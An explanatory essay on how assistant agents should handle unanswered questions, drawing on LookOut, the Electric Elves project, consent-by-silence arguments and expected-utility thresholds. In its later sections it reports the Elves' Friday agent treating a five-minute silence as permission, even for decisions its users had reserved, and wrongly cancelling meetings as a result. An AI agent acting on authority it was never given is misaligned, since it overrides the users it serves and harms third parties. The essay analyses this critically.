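# How autonomous assistant agents should act when the user does not respond

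## Why silence is a decision problem for an assistant agent

An assistant agent is a computer program that carries out tasks for a user and chooses many of the steps itself. It may keep a calendar, answer mail, book travel, or write and run code. These agents ask questions when they lack a fact or the authority to continue, and users often don't answer. Non-response means that the user has not answered by a given time, for whatever reason, and it is neither approval nor refusal. Designers of office assistants faced this problem around 2000, as did designers of coding agents, which can work for long stretches while the user is away, in 2026.

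Suppose Anna meets three colleagues every Tuesday at three. A client asks for the same hour. At two o'clock, Anna's agent messages her to ask whether to move the team meeting to Wednesday at ten. By ten past two, she has not replied. The colleagues and the client are third parties, meaning people other than the user who are affected by the agent's action or delay.

### What the agent can do

The agent has at least eight options, and some of them combine.

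- Wait, either for a set time or without limit.
- Ask Anna again, perhaps by phone instead of mail.
- Ask someone else, such as a colleague who knows her plans.
- Do the work that does not depend on her answer: look up who is free on Wednesday, find a room, draft the notice.
- Take a reversible step, such as a tentative hold on Wednesday at ten that leaves Tuesday's meeting in place.
- Buy time, for instance by asking the client for another hour before giving an answer.
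- Decide for her, and either move the meeting or turn the client down.
- Drop the task and leave her a note to that effect.

Reversibility is how fully someone can restore the earlier state, and how much effort and disruption that involves. Anna can delete a tentative hold in seconds. She can also move the meeting back, but three people may have rearranged their Wednesday by then. She cannot unsend a message to the client.

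*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) names two of the options. A transfer of control hands a decision from the agent to the user, or takes it back. The agent transferred control to Anna when it asked her, and it would take control back by deciding at ten past two. A coordination change alters an arrangement with others to buy time, such as starting a meeting fifteen minutes late. It spares the agent a hasty decision but somewhat inconveniences everyone else. The paper also points out that an agent which hands over a decision by email may not know whether the user has read the message, so Anna may have been handed a decision without knowing it.

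*AutoSwarm* (2026), a design for coordinating many agents at once, combines several of these options. An agent that needs a reply records the question, who should answer it (a person or another agent), and whatever it needs to resume later. Work that depends on the answer stops, while unrelated work continues. If the waiting time runs out, the question stays open and can go to a superior, who may seek clarification, reassign the work, or find that nobody needs the answer any more. If the agent continues without an answer, it carries the gap forward as a known limitation and does not count the missing result as accepted. Many agents are less careful. *AgentHabit* (2026), a classification of how agents behave on everyday tasks, has a separate category for those that proceed on an assumption without flagging it.

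Waiting for the user to answer can do harm, even though it looks cautious because the agent does nothing. This happened with the Electric Elves, a team of assistant agents that a research group at the University of Southern California used in its daily work. In an early version, an agent that had learned to leave a decision to its user would wait indefinitely for the answer. The decision was often whether the user would make it to a meeting on time. Scerri and colleagues report that the other participants came to the meeting place and wasted their time waiting for word from the missing person's agent, which never came.

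The wait cost is what the user or others lose while a decision stays unmade. In the group's later model, this cost never falls over time, and it stops growing at a deadline, when the delay has done all the harm it can. Anna's deadline is three o'clock or a little before. If the agent is still waiting then, the team meeting goes ahead and the client has had no answer. The result is much the same as if someone had decided to turn the client down, although nobody considered whether to do so.

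Asking again has an interruption cost, which is the time and attention the user spends on being asked and on answering. An agent that repeats its question every two minutes lowers the wait cost but raises the interruption cost. Most designs use a timeout, which is how long the agent waits for an answer, and a default action, which is what it does if no answer arrives in that time. The default action may be to do nothing. The best timeout depends on how fast the wait cost grows and how likely an answer still is. The second version of the Electric Elves made this calculation explicit.

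### Clarifying questions and permission requests

An agent asks a clarifying question when it lacks information about what the user wants, and makes a permission request when it needs authority to take a specific action. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, separates the two in its documentation for programmers who build agents. For example, Claude may need to know which database to use for a new project, or it may need permission before it deletes files. Both requests pause the agent until the programmer's software returns a response, and the pause can last indefinitely. The sample code for permission requests treats any typed reply other than "y" as a denial.

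The distinction also appears in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which sorts agents by the role the user plays. A consultant supplies preferences and knowledge. An approver signs off on consequential actions and clears obstacles, and Feng, McDonald and Zhang worry that a user in this role will lose interest and start to approve things without reading them.

Silence has different consequences for the two kinds of request. Anna has a preference about morning meetings whether or not she answers, so the agent can estimate it from other evidence, such as the last five meetings she rescheduled. If it guesses wrong, it has done the task less well than it could have. Permission doesn't exist until Anna gives it. The agent can estimate how likely she is to give it, but it still doesn't have permission, even if she would almost certainly say yes.

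A serious objection to this is that people do sometimes consent by saying nothing. Edward, in *Unintentional Consent*, discusses an example from the philosopher A. John Simmons. A company chairman tells the board that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday at eight instead of the usual Thursday, and asks, "Any objections?" Nobody speaks, and Simmons holds that the members have consented. His conditions for such consent include that there is a reasonable period in which objections are invited or appropriate, and that objecting is reasonably easy. *Tacitly consenting to donate one's organs*, an article on opt-out organ donation, adds that the person should be fully informed of what silence will mean.

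Anna's case does not meet these conditions. The board members were in the room and heard the chairman, but the agent does not know whether Anna has seen its message, and nobody told her that her silence would count as a yes. Edward is more permissive than Simmons. He argues that a board member who daydreams through the announcement may have consented without meaning to, because he was responsible for not paying attention. That reasoning does not apply to a user who missed a message because her phone was off during a flight, since she was not being inattentive.

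An agent can meet the conditions if the user sets them up beforehand. Had Anna told her agent last month, "If I don't answer within half an hour, move internal meetings as you see fit", the authority would come from that instruction, and her silence would merely bring it into play. An agent that writes "I will move the meeting unless you object" on its own initiative has no such instruction behind it. (The law of agency and developers' written guidelines have their own rules about when silence binds someone.)

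The wording of a question does not always show whether the agent needs a detail or permission. "Wednesday or Thursday?" sounds like a request for a detail, and it is one if Anna asked her agent to find another time for the meeting, because she has already authorised the move. But if the move was the agent's own idea, the agent is assuming permission she never gave, and guessing which day she would choose does not supply that permission.

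Software that records replies can separate these cases. The Model Context Protocol (2025), a standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data, distinguishes between a user who accepts a request, one who declines it, and one who closes the dialog without choosing. The program might offer alternatives if the user declines, or ask again later if the user closes the dialog. An untouched dialog provides even less information than a closed one, which at least suggests that someone was there to close it.

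### Why people do not answer

Anna may not have seen the question, or she may have seen it and be busy or still thinking. She may not care which day the meeting falls on, or she may object and be putting off saying so. The sensible next step depends on why she hasn't replied. The agent should try another channel if she missed the message, wait if she is thinking, and decide for her if she does not mind and it already has the authority.

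Research on office email gives some evidence of how common the middle cases are. In *Characterizing and Predicting Email Deferral Behavior*, Sarrafzadeh, Awadallah and colleagues (2019) interviewed 15 Microsoft employees about messages they had seen and left for later, and analysed the logs of 40,000 users of a commercial email program. All 15 said that they often put messages off. In the logs, 16% of the people active on a weekday had deferred at least one email. The reason participants gave most often was the time or effort a message required, including whether they knew the answer, had to do another task first, or would have to interrupt other work. One participant flagged messages because he was running into a meeting. Another wanted to let a question "roll at the back of my mind" before replying. Some left messages alone because another recipient could deal with them.

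One interviewee sometimes chose not to reply, reasoning that a sender with an urgent need would write again or come to the office. The first silence from such a user means little, because the user is waiting to see whether the request is urgent enough to repeat. An agent that never asks twice would misread that silence every time. It is uncertain how far the interviews apply to software, since the senders were people and some of the motives were social. One participant, for example, did not want to seem too available to colleagues. Such motives may matter less when the sender is a program.

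### What silence reveals about the answer

A user's silence can be evidence about what they want, even when it doesn't grant permission. The strength and direction of that evidence depend on which users tend to reply quickly. The following numbers are illustrative and don't come from an experiment.

Suppose that of 100 requests like the one to Anna, she would approve 90 and refuse 10. She replies within ten minutes to 60% of the requests she would approve and 80% of those she would refuse. After ten minutes, she has not answered 36 of the requests she would approve and 2 of those she would refuse. The chance that she would approve an unanswered request is therefore 36 out of 38, or about 94.7%, up from 90% at the start.

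Now suppose she is slow to refuse, and only 30% of her objections arrive within ten minutes. The silent cases then include 7 refusals and the same 36 approvals, so the chance of approval falls to 36 in 43, or about 83.7%. If she never saw the question, all 100 cases are silent and the chance stays at 90%.

| Situation | Silent approvals | Silent refusals | Chance of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectors reply faster than approvers | 36 | 2 | 94.7% |
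| Objectors reply more slowly | 36 | 7 | 83.7% |
| Nobody saw the question | 90 | 10 | 90% |

In general, if $p$ is the share of requests the user would approve, and $a$ and $o$ are the chances that an approver and an objector reply within the time allowed, then

$$P(\text{approve} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{p(1-a)}{p(1-a) + (1-p)(1-o)}.$$

Silence changes the estimate only through the ratio of $1-a$ to $1-o$. Doubt about whether the message got through brings that ratio closer to one. If there is a 50% chance that Anna never saw the question, the 94.7% drops to about 91.3% and the 83.7% rises to about 88.1%, so her silence loses most of its value as evidence.

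In conversation, refusals tend to come more slowly than acceptances. Bögels, Kendrick and Levinson (2015), in *Never Say No … How the Brain Interprets the Pregnant Pause in Conversation*, cite counts in which refusals made up 37% of responses to requests, offers and the like, but about two thirds of the English responses that came after 700 milliseconds or more. They then played Dutch telephone exchanges to listeners while recording electrical activity in the brain. After a 300-millisecond pause, a "no" produced a stronger response of the type associated with unexpected words than a "yes" did. After a full second, the difference disappeared, presumably because the listeners had begun to expect a refusal.

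This does not apply to messages on a screen. In a telephone call, both people know that the question has been heard, but in email a long gap is normal. *Evolution of Conversations in the Age of Email Overload* (Kooti, Aiello and colleagues, 2015) reports that, among pairs of Yahoo Mail users who wrote to each other regularly, half of all replies came within 47 minutes and more than 90% within a day. So ten minutes after a message, most of the replies that will eventually come have not arrived. People also answered a smaller share of their email on days when they received more of it, so a user's silence may reflect a busy day rather than their view of the question.

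Individuals also differ in what their silence means. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (*Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, 2015) asked people to teach a virtual agent simple behaviour through reward and punishment, and built a probability model of the same form as the one above, with an allowance for trainers' mistakes. In 125 of 227 training sessions, the person usually rewarded correct actions and did not respond to wrong ones, so silence meant "wrong". In 6 sessions, the person usually punished wrong actions and did not respond to correct ones, so silence meant "correct". The person usually responded to both in another 93 sessions, and seldom to either in the remaining 3. The paper's algorithms could work out a trainer's habit during training and then learn from the silences too. However, those trainers were there to watch the agent, and Anna's agent cannot assume that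 she is watching.

The agent can use such an estimate to choose an action once it also assigns a value to each outcome. Expected utility is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up. Suppose moving the meeting gains 10 points if Anna wanted it moved and loses 50 if she did not, while leaving it alone scores 0. If the probability that she wanted it moved is 90%, moving it has an expected utility of 4 points (9 minus 5). At 94.7% the expected utility is 6.8, and at 83.7% it is only 0.2. The same ten minutes of silence can therefore make moving the meeting look clearly worthwhile or barely better than leaving it alone, depending on a habit of Anna's that the agent may never have observed. LookOut, an early mail and calendar assistant, used calculations like these to set its thresholds for acting, asking or doing nothing.

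An agent could learn Anna's habits from her past replies, but it risks over-generalising, or applying a rule learned from some cases to a case where it does not hold. If she has always refused quickly from her desk, her past replies support the rule that ten minutes of silence mean yes. When she is on a plane, the agent will apply that rule to a message she has not seen.

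## LookOut: weighing an interruption against a wrong guess

LookOut was an experimental add-on to Microsoft Outlook that read the user's email and offered to make calendar entries from it. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research used it in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) to address a disagreement among designers of the time. Some wanted software that acted on the user's behalf, and others wanted better tools that the user operated directly. Horvitz proposed that the software choose case by case, by comparing how much an interruption would bother the user with how much harm a wrong guess would do.

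When the user opened a message, LookOut searched it for signs of a meeting and worked out the date. If a colleague had written "tomorrow" the day before, LookOut took it to mean today. It could then open the calendar and fill in an appointment for the user to correct and save. If it could not find a specific day and time, it showed a whole week and let the user finish. Horvitz recommended that programs in general do less when unsure, but do it correctly, so that the user has less to undo.

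### Doing nothing, asking or acting

LookOut first used a text classifier, a program that sorts messages by their wording, to estimate the probability that the user wanted help with scheduling. The classifier was trained on about 500 messages that called for the calendar and 500 that did not. If the probability was low, LookOut did nothing, though the user could still start it by clicking an icon. If the probability was in the middle range, it asked whether the user wanted to see the calendar or make an appointment. If the probability was high, it prepared the entry without asking.

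In one mode, an animated character asked the question aloud and listened for the answer. If the user said "sure" or "do it", LookOut prepared the appointment. If the user said "not now" or closed the message, the character nodded and disappeared. If the user ignored the question, the character waited for a while, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared, and LookOut by default did nothing. The wait depended on the estimated probability that the user wanted the service, and was presumably longer when that probability was higher, although Horvitz does not give the formula. It also grew longer if the microphone picked up a "hmmm" or an "uh". Horvitz wanted LookOut to behave like a "courteous butler" who notices when someone is too busy to respond.

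The "hmmm" was useful because it showed that the user had heard the question and was thinking about it. Anna's agent messages her phone, so it has no such evidence. LookOut could also give up with little harm, because its user was at the computer with the email open and could click the icon at any time. Doing nothing is a worse default when other people are waiting, and the second version of the Electric Elves included the burden on them in its calculation.

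LookOut continued to learn from its user by storing a message as relevant to scheduling if the user opened the calendar within a set time of reading it. If a user ignored an offer of help because the phone rang, and then never opened the calendar, LookOut would presumably have stored the message as an example of one that needed no help, and so learned from the non-response as if it were a refusal.

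LookOut also had to decide how long to wait before making an offer, because an offer that arrives while the user is still reading is a distraction. Horvitz's team recorded how long several users spent on a message before they opened the calendar themselves. People took longer over longer messages, following an S-shaped curve that flattens out for the longest ones. In the sample Horvitz plots for one user, the times are all within about ten seconds. LookOut used a curve of this kind as its standard delay. Users could also have the program fit the curve to their own habits or choose a fixed delay. A related patent, *Waiting prior to engaging in action for enhancement of automated service*, describes a delay between a minimum and a maximum time.

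### The threshold for acting without asking

Horvitz assigned a utility to each of four outcomes: the program acts or does not act, and the user wants the action or does not. Only two differences between these utilities affect the choice. Let $g$ be what the user gains if the program takes a wanted action instead of doing nothing, and let $l$ be what the user loses if it takes an unwanted one. If $p$ is the probability that the user wants the action, the expected utility of acting, compared with doing nothing, is

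$$EU(\text{act}) = pg - (1-p)l.$$

This is positive when $pg$ is greater than $(1-p)l$. Adding $pl$ to both sides gives $p(l+g) > l$, so the program should act only if

$$p > \frac{l}{l+g}.$$

If a wrong action does twenty times as much harm as a right one does good ($g = 1$, $l = 20$), the threshold is 20/21, or 95.2%, so the agent has to be right more than twenty times for every mistake.

With the earlier gain of 10 and loss of 50, the threshold for moving Anna's meeting was 83.3%, so moving it was barely worthwhile at a probability of 83.7%. With a gain of 1 and a loss of 20, the agent should not move the meeting even when Anna's silence raises the probability to 94.7%.

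The threshold changes with the user's situation. Horvitz pointed out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold. If the loss doubles from 20 to 40, for example, the threshold rises to 97.6%. A large screen lowers it, because an unwanted window is less likely to cover the user's work. It also falls when the user is in a hurry, because missing a chance to help then does more harm. If the gain from helping rises from 1 to 5 while the loss stays at 20, the threshold falls to 80%.

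LookOut only drafted an appointment that the user still had to save, and closing an unwanted draft took a click. If that inconvenience is half as large as the benefit of a wanted draft, the threshold for drafting is only 33%. Turning down Anna's client by email would need a much higher threshold. An agent that can do both needs a separate threshold for each action, rather than a single setting for how independent it is. Horvitz reports no trial that compared people working with and without LookOut, so the paper is better evidence for this way of reasoning than for the product.

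### The value of asking a user who may not answer

Horvitz treated asking as a third option with its own utilities. Asking does less harm than taking an action the user doesn't want, but is less helpful than taking one the user does want. This gives two thresholds, one between doing nothing and asking, and one between asking and acting. His equations have no separate outcome for a question that the user ignores, although LookOut had a procedure for that case.

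The missing outcome is easy to add. Let $c$ be the interruption cost and $r$ the probability that the user replies, and suppose that the agent does nothing if no reply comes. The user gains $g$ only if she wants the action and also replies, so

$$EU(\text{ask}) = rpg - c.$$

Asking is better than doing nothing only if $rpg > c$. With $p = 0.9$, $g = 1$ and $c = 0.2$, the user must answer more than 0.2/0.9, or about 22%, of the agent's questions. Strictly, only approvals matter here, because the agent does nothing after either a refusal or a silence. If Anna is quick to refuse requests but leaves the ones she would approve unanswered, her agent gains little by asking.

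Comparing the formula for asking with the one for acting gives the upper threshold. Acting is better than asking when

$$p > \frac{l-c}{l+g(1-r)}.$$

The table uses the same values as before for the gain (1), the loss (20) and the interruption cost (0.2). It assumes that the user is as likely to reply when she would approve as when she would refuse.

| Chance of a reply | Do nothing if approval is less likely than | Ask if approval is between | Act if approval is more likely than |
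|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 20% and 99% | 99% |
| 60% | 33.3% | 33.3% and 97.1% | 97.1% |
| 30% | 66.7% | 66.7% and 95.7% | 95.7% |
| 21% | 95.2% | never | 95.2% |

The less often the user replies, the smaller the range in which asking is the best choice. At a 21% reply rate the range disappears, and the agent must choose between acting and doing nothing. The last column therefore implies that an agent should be readier to act without asking when its user seldom replies. This is sensible for clarifying questions but would be perverse for permission requests, because users would give away more authority the less they were around.

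The 22% figure also assumes that Anna bears the full interruption cost even if she never looks at the question. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) separates the cost of notifying a person from the cost of answering, in a scheduling model for several agents that share one user. If the notification accounts for 0.05 of Anna's 0.2 and the reply for the other 0.15, which she bears only when she answers, the condition becomes $r(0.9 - 0.15) > 0.05$, and a reply rate of about 7% is enough. Asking a user who rarely responds can therefore be worthwhile if the agent can leave the question quietly, but not if it telephones her.

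### What an interruption costs

These calculations need a value for $c$. Much of the evidence for it comes from desktop computing in the 2000s, when the interruptions were mostly email and chat alerts. Researchers either asked people what an interruption was worth to them or recorded how interruptions affected their work.

Horvitz and Apacible, in *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption* (2003), measured the cost of an interruption as the amount in dollars a person would pay to avoid it. They filmed two people at work for five one-hour sessions each and logged their computer activity. Each person then watched the video, marked when an interruption would have had a low, medium or high cost, and could give each level a price for each type of interruption, such as a phone call or a silent alert. A statistical model trained on these recordings identified the right level 73% of the time for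 one person and 64% for the other, compared with 53% and 37% for always guessing that person's most common level.

Those accuracies are probably too high. Horvitz and Apacible cut the recordings into two-second pieces and chose the test pieces at random, so many of them were right next to pieces the model had trained on. When they tested each person's model on the other person, accuracy fell to 28% and 32%, which was worse than guessing the most common level. A model trained on three people together reached 55% and 66%. An agent that takes its estimate of $c$ from another user may therefore do worse than one that uses a fixed value.

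A year later, *BusyBody*, by Horvitz, Koch and Apacible, replaced the video with a small window that appeared at intervals, with the sound of a harp, and asked whether the user was busy. The window vanished after 60 seconds without a response. The program counted an unanswered question as "busy" if the person had been using the computer or talking at the time. Inferring availability from silence is more plausible than inferring approval or refusal, though someone who ignored the window out of irritation would also have counted as busy. After several weeks, the models for four employees predicted with 70% to 87% accuracy whether each was busy. One user put the cost of an interruption at a dollar when busy and nothing when free. Participants found the questions, which were themselves interruptions, somewhat annoying.

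An agent can also make an interruption less disruptive by choosing a better moment. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 1999) proposed weighing the harm of delaying an alert against the disruption of delivering it. *Balancing Awareness and Interruption* (Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani, 2005) examined a simple version, in which the program holds an alert until the user is free but never longer than a fixed limit. The study recorded 4,803 busy periods from 113 Microsoft employees over three working days. The employees had written their own rules for what counted as busy, based on computer activity and nearby conversation. The average busy period lasted 43 seconds, and most ended within a minute or two.

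A message is more likely to arrive during a long busy period than a short one, so the average wait is slightly longer than these figures suggest. If messages arrive at random, the reported average and spread imply a wait of about 53 seconds, which is still short for most questions an office assistant asks. The researchers also compared a week of email for two employees with the times when they were busy. Delaying alerts by up to four minutes would have cut the number that reached them while busy from 20 to 4 for one and from 80 to none for the other. The test did not actually delay the employees' alerts, and a person who has stopped typing for a moment may still be deep in thought.

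*Notification, Disruption, and Memory* (Cutrell, Czerwinski and Horvitz, 2001) found that instant messages generally disrupted computer tasks, especially fast searches in which people reacted to what was on the screen. *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks* (Iqbal and Horvitz, 2007) logged 2,267 hours of activity by 27 people at Microsoft over two weeks. They received about four email alerts and three chat alerts an hour, and switched to the relevant program within 15 seconds of 41% of email alerts and 71% of chat alerts. When they did not go to their mail at once, they took seven and a half minutes on average to do so. An agent with a one-minute timeout would often give up before such a user had looked at its message.

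After switching to email, people spent about nine and a half minutes away from their original task. Those who had switched at once then took another sixteen and a half minutes, on average, to resume it properly. These averages should not be treated as the time lost to one question. People who had waited and switched in their own time took nearly as long to resume, just under sixteen minutes, so much of the delay seems to come from leaving the task at all. Some people were away far longer than others, and not all of the time was wasted, because people also read and wrote other messages. People returned sooner when the window they had been working in was still mostly visible, which suggests that an agent should avoid covering the user's work with its question.

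Laboratory experiments produced much smaller numbers. Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis (2008), in *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, asked 12 students to program a simulated video recorder. Every few seconds the screen switched to another task, in which they followed a moving aeroplane symbol with the mouse for 3, 8 or 13 seconds. They took 1.55 seconds to make their next click after an interruption, compared with 0.95 seconds between clicks without one. The interruption added about 0.6 seconds on top of the time spent on the other task.

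A second experiment used interruptions of up to 58 seconds. The fitted delay rose from about 1.2 seconds after a 3-second interruption to 1.8 seconds after a 58-second one. Most of the increase came early, and the effect began to level off somewhere between 13 and 23 seconds. Monk and colleagues attribute this to memory for an unfinished step fading quickly at first and then more slowly. In a third experiment, more demanding interruptions led to longer delays.

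The gap between half a second and a quarter of an hour comes largely from what the studies measured. The students had one simple task, and the screen returned them to it automatically, while the office workers could go and do something else. Anna's situation is more like the students' if she can answer a question with one tap, without leaving her document, and more like the office workers' if she has to go to her inbox.

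Suppose moving the meeting saves Anna five minutes, and there is a 90% chance she wants it moved. If she needs ten seconds to answer a question and about half a second to resume her work, the question is worth asking as long as she replies to at least about 4% of such questions. If each question takes up more than four and a half minutes of her time, asking is not worthwhile even if she always replies. Where the question appears can therefore matter more than how sure the agent is.

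An agent that asks less may still distract its user. In a later field study, Iqbal and Horvitz (2010) asked people to turn off their email notifications for a week. Some checked their email less often, but others checked it more. About a quarter of notifications led people to switch to their email immediately, and people valued knowing what had arrived even though they knew notifications could distract them. A user who hears nothing from an agent may likewise check what it is doing.

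Questions from an AI agent also differ from ordinary mail alerts because the user has delegated the task and may have forgotten the details, so answering can mean working out what the agent has done so far. In the 2026 model, someone must supply values for the burden of notifying the user and the burden of answering. Wang and colleagues mention an internal Anthropic study in which employees handled competing requests from agents and built tools to sort them. They also cite 2026 work by Dong and colleagues, who weigh the expected benefit of a question against the mental effort it requires. Both suggest that the old concern about office alerts now applies to agents, but the figures from the 2000s are at best a rough guide to the burden of an agent's question.

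### Can users supply the numbers?

One objection is that people do not know these utilities. Anna may be sure that a wrongly moved meeting is worse than a missed chance to move it, yet have no idea whether it is five times as bad or fifty. If she guesses, any calculation that uses her guess will be no more reliable than the guess itself.

LookOut let users set the two probability thresholds directly instead of stating utilities. Horvitz noted that such thresholds still imply a set of utilities. A threshold of 95% implies that a wrong action is 19 times as bad as a right one is good, and a threshold of 99% implies 99 times. The two settings look similar on a slider, but the second implies that a mistake is more than five times as serious. Users who cannot state this ratio may not realise that they choose one when they set a threshold.

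Another approach is to ask people what they would pay to avoid an interruption. Horvitz and Apacible found that users were comfortable answering this, and *Bayesphone* (2005) asked people to price a ringing phone in the same way. But the prices people give may well be too low, because participants in the 2007 field study seemed largely unaware of how much time they spent on alerts and on what followed.

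People probably find it easier to judge consequences than to put numbers on them. The email tool that came out of the 2005 study let users choose how long to delay each class of message and showed them how many alerts per hour to expect. An agent could similarly show Anna which of last month's meetings it would have moved under each setting, so that she could object to particular cases.

Programs can also learn from what users do, as LookOut did with its timing. In *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, Achloptas and Horvitz worked on cost functions for which a program can find the best delay with simple tests. Observing users works well for frequent behavior, such as how long someone reads before opening the calendar. It reveals much less about rare, serious mistakes, because a user who has never lost a client to a wrongly sent email has left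 no record of how bad that would be.

The most convincing reply is that the agent rarely needs an exact value. If it is 90% sure that Anna would approve, acting is better than doing nothing only if a wrong move is less than nine times as bad as a right one is good. Anna can probably say whether the ratio is above or below nine. If it is close to nine, the choice matters little, because acting and doing nothing have almost the same expected utility.

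This reply works only if the agent's probability is reliable, and it may be as doubtful as Anna's number. Even with 475 comparable past requests, of which she approved 95%, the standard error of the estimate is one percentage point, so the true rate could be 94% or 96%, which are on opposite sides of the 95.2% threshold. For a meeting, the error is tolerable because the stakes are small. For an action such as deleting files, the loss could be anything from a minute's annoyance to a year's work, and a rough answer from the user can't settle whether the agent's probability is above the threshold.

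## Electric Elves, first version: learned rules and a five-minute timeout

Researchers at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute built the Electric Elves agents to help run their own group. Each researcher had an agent called Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. Unlike LookOut, which drafted appointments for a user who was at the computer and still had to save them, the Elves acted for people who were often somewhere else, and the agents' actions changed other people's plans. In the first version, Friday learned from its user's past choices what to do and when to ask, so nobody had to state utilities or set thresholds.

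### The system and its users

If a user was running late, Friday could reschedule the meeting and notify the other participants' Fridays, which told their own users. It could also volunteer its user to speak at a research meeting, order meals by fax, and post the user's location on a web page. According to *Electric Elves* (Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues, 2002), Friday located its user through the calendar, activity on the user's computer, a GPS receiver when the user was outside the building, and infrared signals inside it. It reached the user through the workstation, by voice, or on a mobile phone or Palm Pilot, a handheld computer.

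When a user seemed too far away to reach a meeting in time, Friday asked whether to cancel it, delay it or let it go ahead without them. It therefore tended to ask when the user was travelling or held up elsewhere, and so was less likely to reply.

Published user counts differ slightly. Chalupsky and colleagues describe nine Fridays for nine people, in a system of about 15 agents that also included a flight tracker and a meeting scheduler. Scerri and colleagues count ten users, with five to ten Fridays usually running and a few temporary ones for visitors. A 2008 retrospective by Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, *Electric Elves: What Went Wrong and Why*, gives "almost a dozen" assistants, each representing one person. These counts are compatible if nine or ten people used the system regularly and the retrospective's figure was rounded up or included visitors. All three papers describe the same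 seven months, June to December 2000.

The meeting counts are harder to reconcile. Scerri and colleagues report that the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings, while Chalupsky and colleagues report 1,128, of which 285 were rescheduled, 230 automatically and 55 by hand. Neither paper explains the difference. One may have counted each meeting once and the other once per participant, but that is a guess. These totals mostly describe the redesigned system, because daily use by several people began only after the team replaced the first version, according to Scerri and colleagues.

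### Two decision trees

The team borrowed its method from CAP, a program that learned to advise a user on scheduling meetings. A user could ignore bad advice from CAP, but Friday could act on its own prediction.

Both programs learned decision trees, which are sets of if-then splits. The learning algorithm, C4.5, starts with past cases, each described by several attributes and labelled with the user's choice. It splits the cases by the attribute that best separates the choices, then repeats this within each group until further splits stop helping. A new case follows the splits to the end of a branch and receives the most common choice among the past cases there.

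Friday used two such trees. Scerri, Tambe and colleagues (2000), in *Don't Cancel My Barcelona Trip*, describe the procedure, which went roughly as follows:

1. Friday collected facts about the situation, such as the user's seniority and current location, and the meeting's place, time and number of attendees.
2. A "choice tree", which used eleven attributes, predicted what the user would do. The options included delaying the meeting by five minutes, cancelling it, and announcing that the user would not attend.
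3. An "ask tree", which used twelve attributes, predicted whether the user would want to confirm that action. One of its attributes was apparently the choice tree's prediction.
4. If the ask tree predicted that the user did not need to confirm, Friday acted. Otherwise it asked.

During training, Friday opened a dialog that explained the problem and listed the possible actions. A check-box let the user say whether Friday should ask for confirmation in similar situations. The selected action became an example for the choice tree, and the check-box answer became one for the ask tree.

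The check-box left the algorithm to decide which situations were similar. If Anna let her agent delay a chat with a colleague without asking, the decision tree might extend that permission to every meeting in the same room. She would have had only the chat in mind and would not have seen that the learned rule covered the other meetings.

An early trial seemed encouraging. Five people used the system for two weeks, sharing two Palm Pilots and a GPS receiver, and the researchers published results for two of the more experienced users. One user's agent handled 20 decisions and made no errors after the first ten meetings, and this user let it act alone in every case. The other user chose different actions for different meetings. That agent kept making errors over its ten decisions, and the user never let it act alone.

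Both users reacted sensibly to what they had seen, but ten correct predictions are weak evidence of reliability. An agent that is wrong one time in five still has about a one-in-nine chance of getting ten in a row right, and the next meeting may not resemble the last ten.

### The five-minute timeout

The ask tree predicted whether a user wanted to be asked about a decision, but it had no procedure for a question that went unanswered. Chalupsky and colleagues explain that users would sometimes refuse to let the agent make a type of decision itself and then be unavailable when one came up. This led to the indefinite waits that kept the users' coworkers sitting in the meeting room.

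The team's solution was to have Friday carry out the choice tree's prediction if the user did not respond within five minutes. Scerri and colleagues report that performance improved, presumably because people no longer waited for answers that never came.

However, the timeout treated silence as permission, even for decisions that users had told Friday not to make without asking them. Previously, Friday would not act on these decisions without an answer. Now, if a user did not answer within five minutes, Friday took the same action it would have taken if the user had let it act alone.

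The timeout also gave Friday control when its predictions were likely to be poor. The second user in the trial presumably kept control because the agent made so many errors. Whenever this user missed a question, the timeout would have returned the decision to the same unreliable choice tree. Averaging over all of Friday's decisions would hide this problem, because the easy decisions that users trusted it to make would raise the average.

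A single five-minute timeout also didn't suit every question. Five minutes is a long wait when people have already gathered for a meeting. But when the group needed a speaker, its agents held an auction in which each person could offer to present. Offers could arrive over several days, so an agent could usually have waited much longer than five minutes for its user to decide whether to volunteer.

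### The four failures

The team then ran this version around the clock, and Scerri and colleagues describe four of its failures. Two of the affected users, Milind Tambe and David Pynadath, were among the system's designers, so they knew how Friday worked far better than an ordinary office worker would. The researchers do not report how many decisions the first version made, so its failure rate cannot be calculated from these four cases.

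| Failure | Timeout | Learned rule | Effect on other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelled a meeting with the division director | No role reported | Over-generalised | Cost of cancelling ignored |
| Cancelled the weekly research meeting | Forced a decision | Chose the wrong action | Cost of cancelling ignored |
| Delayed one meeting almost 50 times | No role reported | Applied correctly | Repeated disruption ignored |
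| Volunteered a user who did not want to present | Forced a decision | Over-generalised | Others could rely on a false offer |

Tambe's Friday wrongly cancelled his meeting with the division director because it had over-generalised from its training examples. The way Friday used the learned rule was also at fault. A decision tree that chooses between two actions picks whichever was more common in similar past cases, so it acts whenever the probability that acting is right exceeds 50%. By LookOut's formula, that threshold is right only if a wrong action does as much harm as a right one does good. Wrongly cancelling on the director probably does far more harm than rightly cancelling does good, so Friday would have cancelled too readily even if its probabilities had been accurate. Scerri and colleagues likewise concluded that the agent needed to consider the harm a risky decision could do.

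**The weekly research meeting.** When a timeout forced Pynadath's Friday to act without his answer, its choice tree made it wrongly cancel the whole group's meeting. A longer timeout would have helped only if Pynadath had answered in the extra time, but a better default action could have helped even without an answer. Friday might have delayed the meeting by 15 minutes, which would have inconvenienced the group but given him longer to reply, or it might have let the others start without him. Scerri and colleagues recommend a delay in this case. The tree did not favor one because it predicted Pynadath's choice without considering how many people would suffer if the prediction was wrong.

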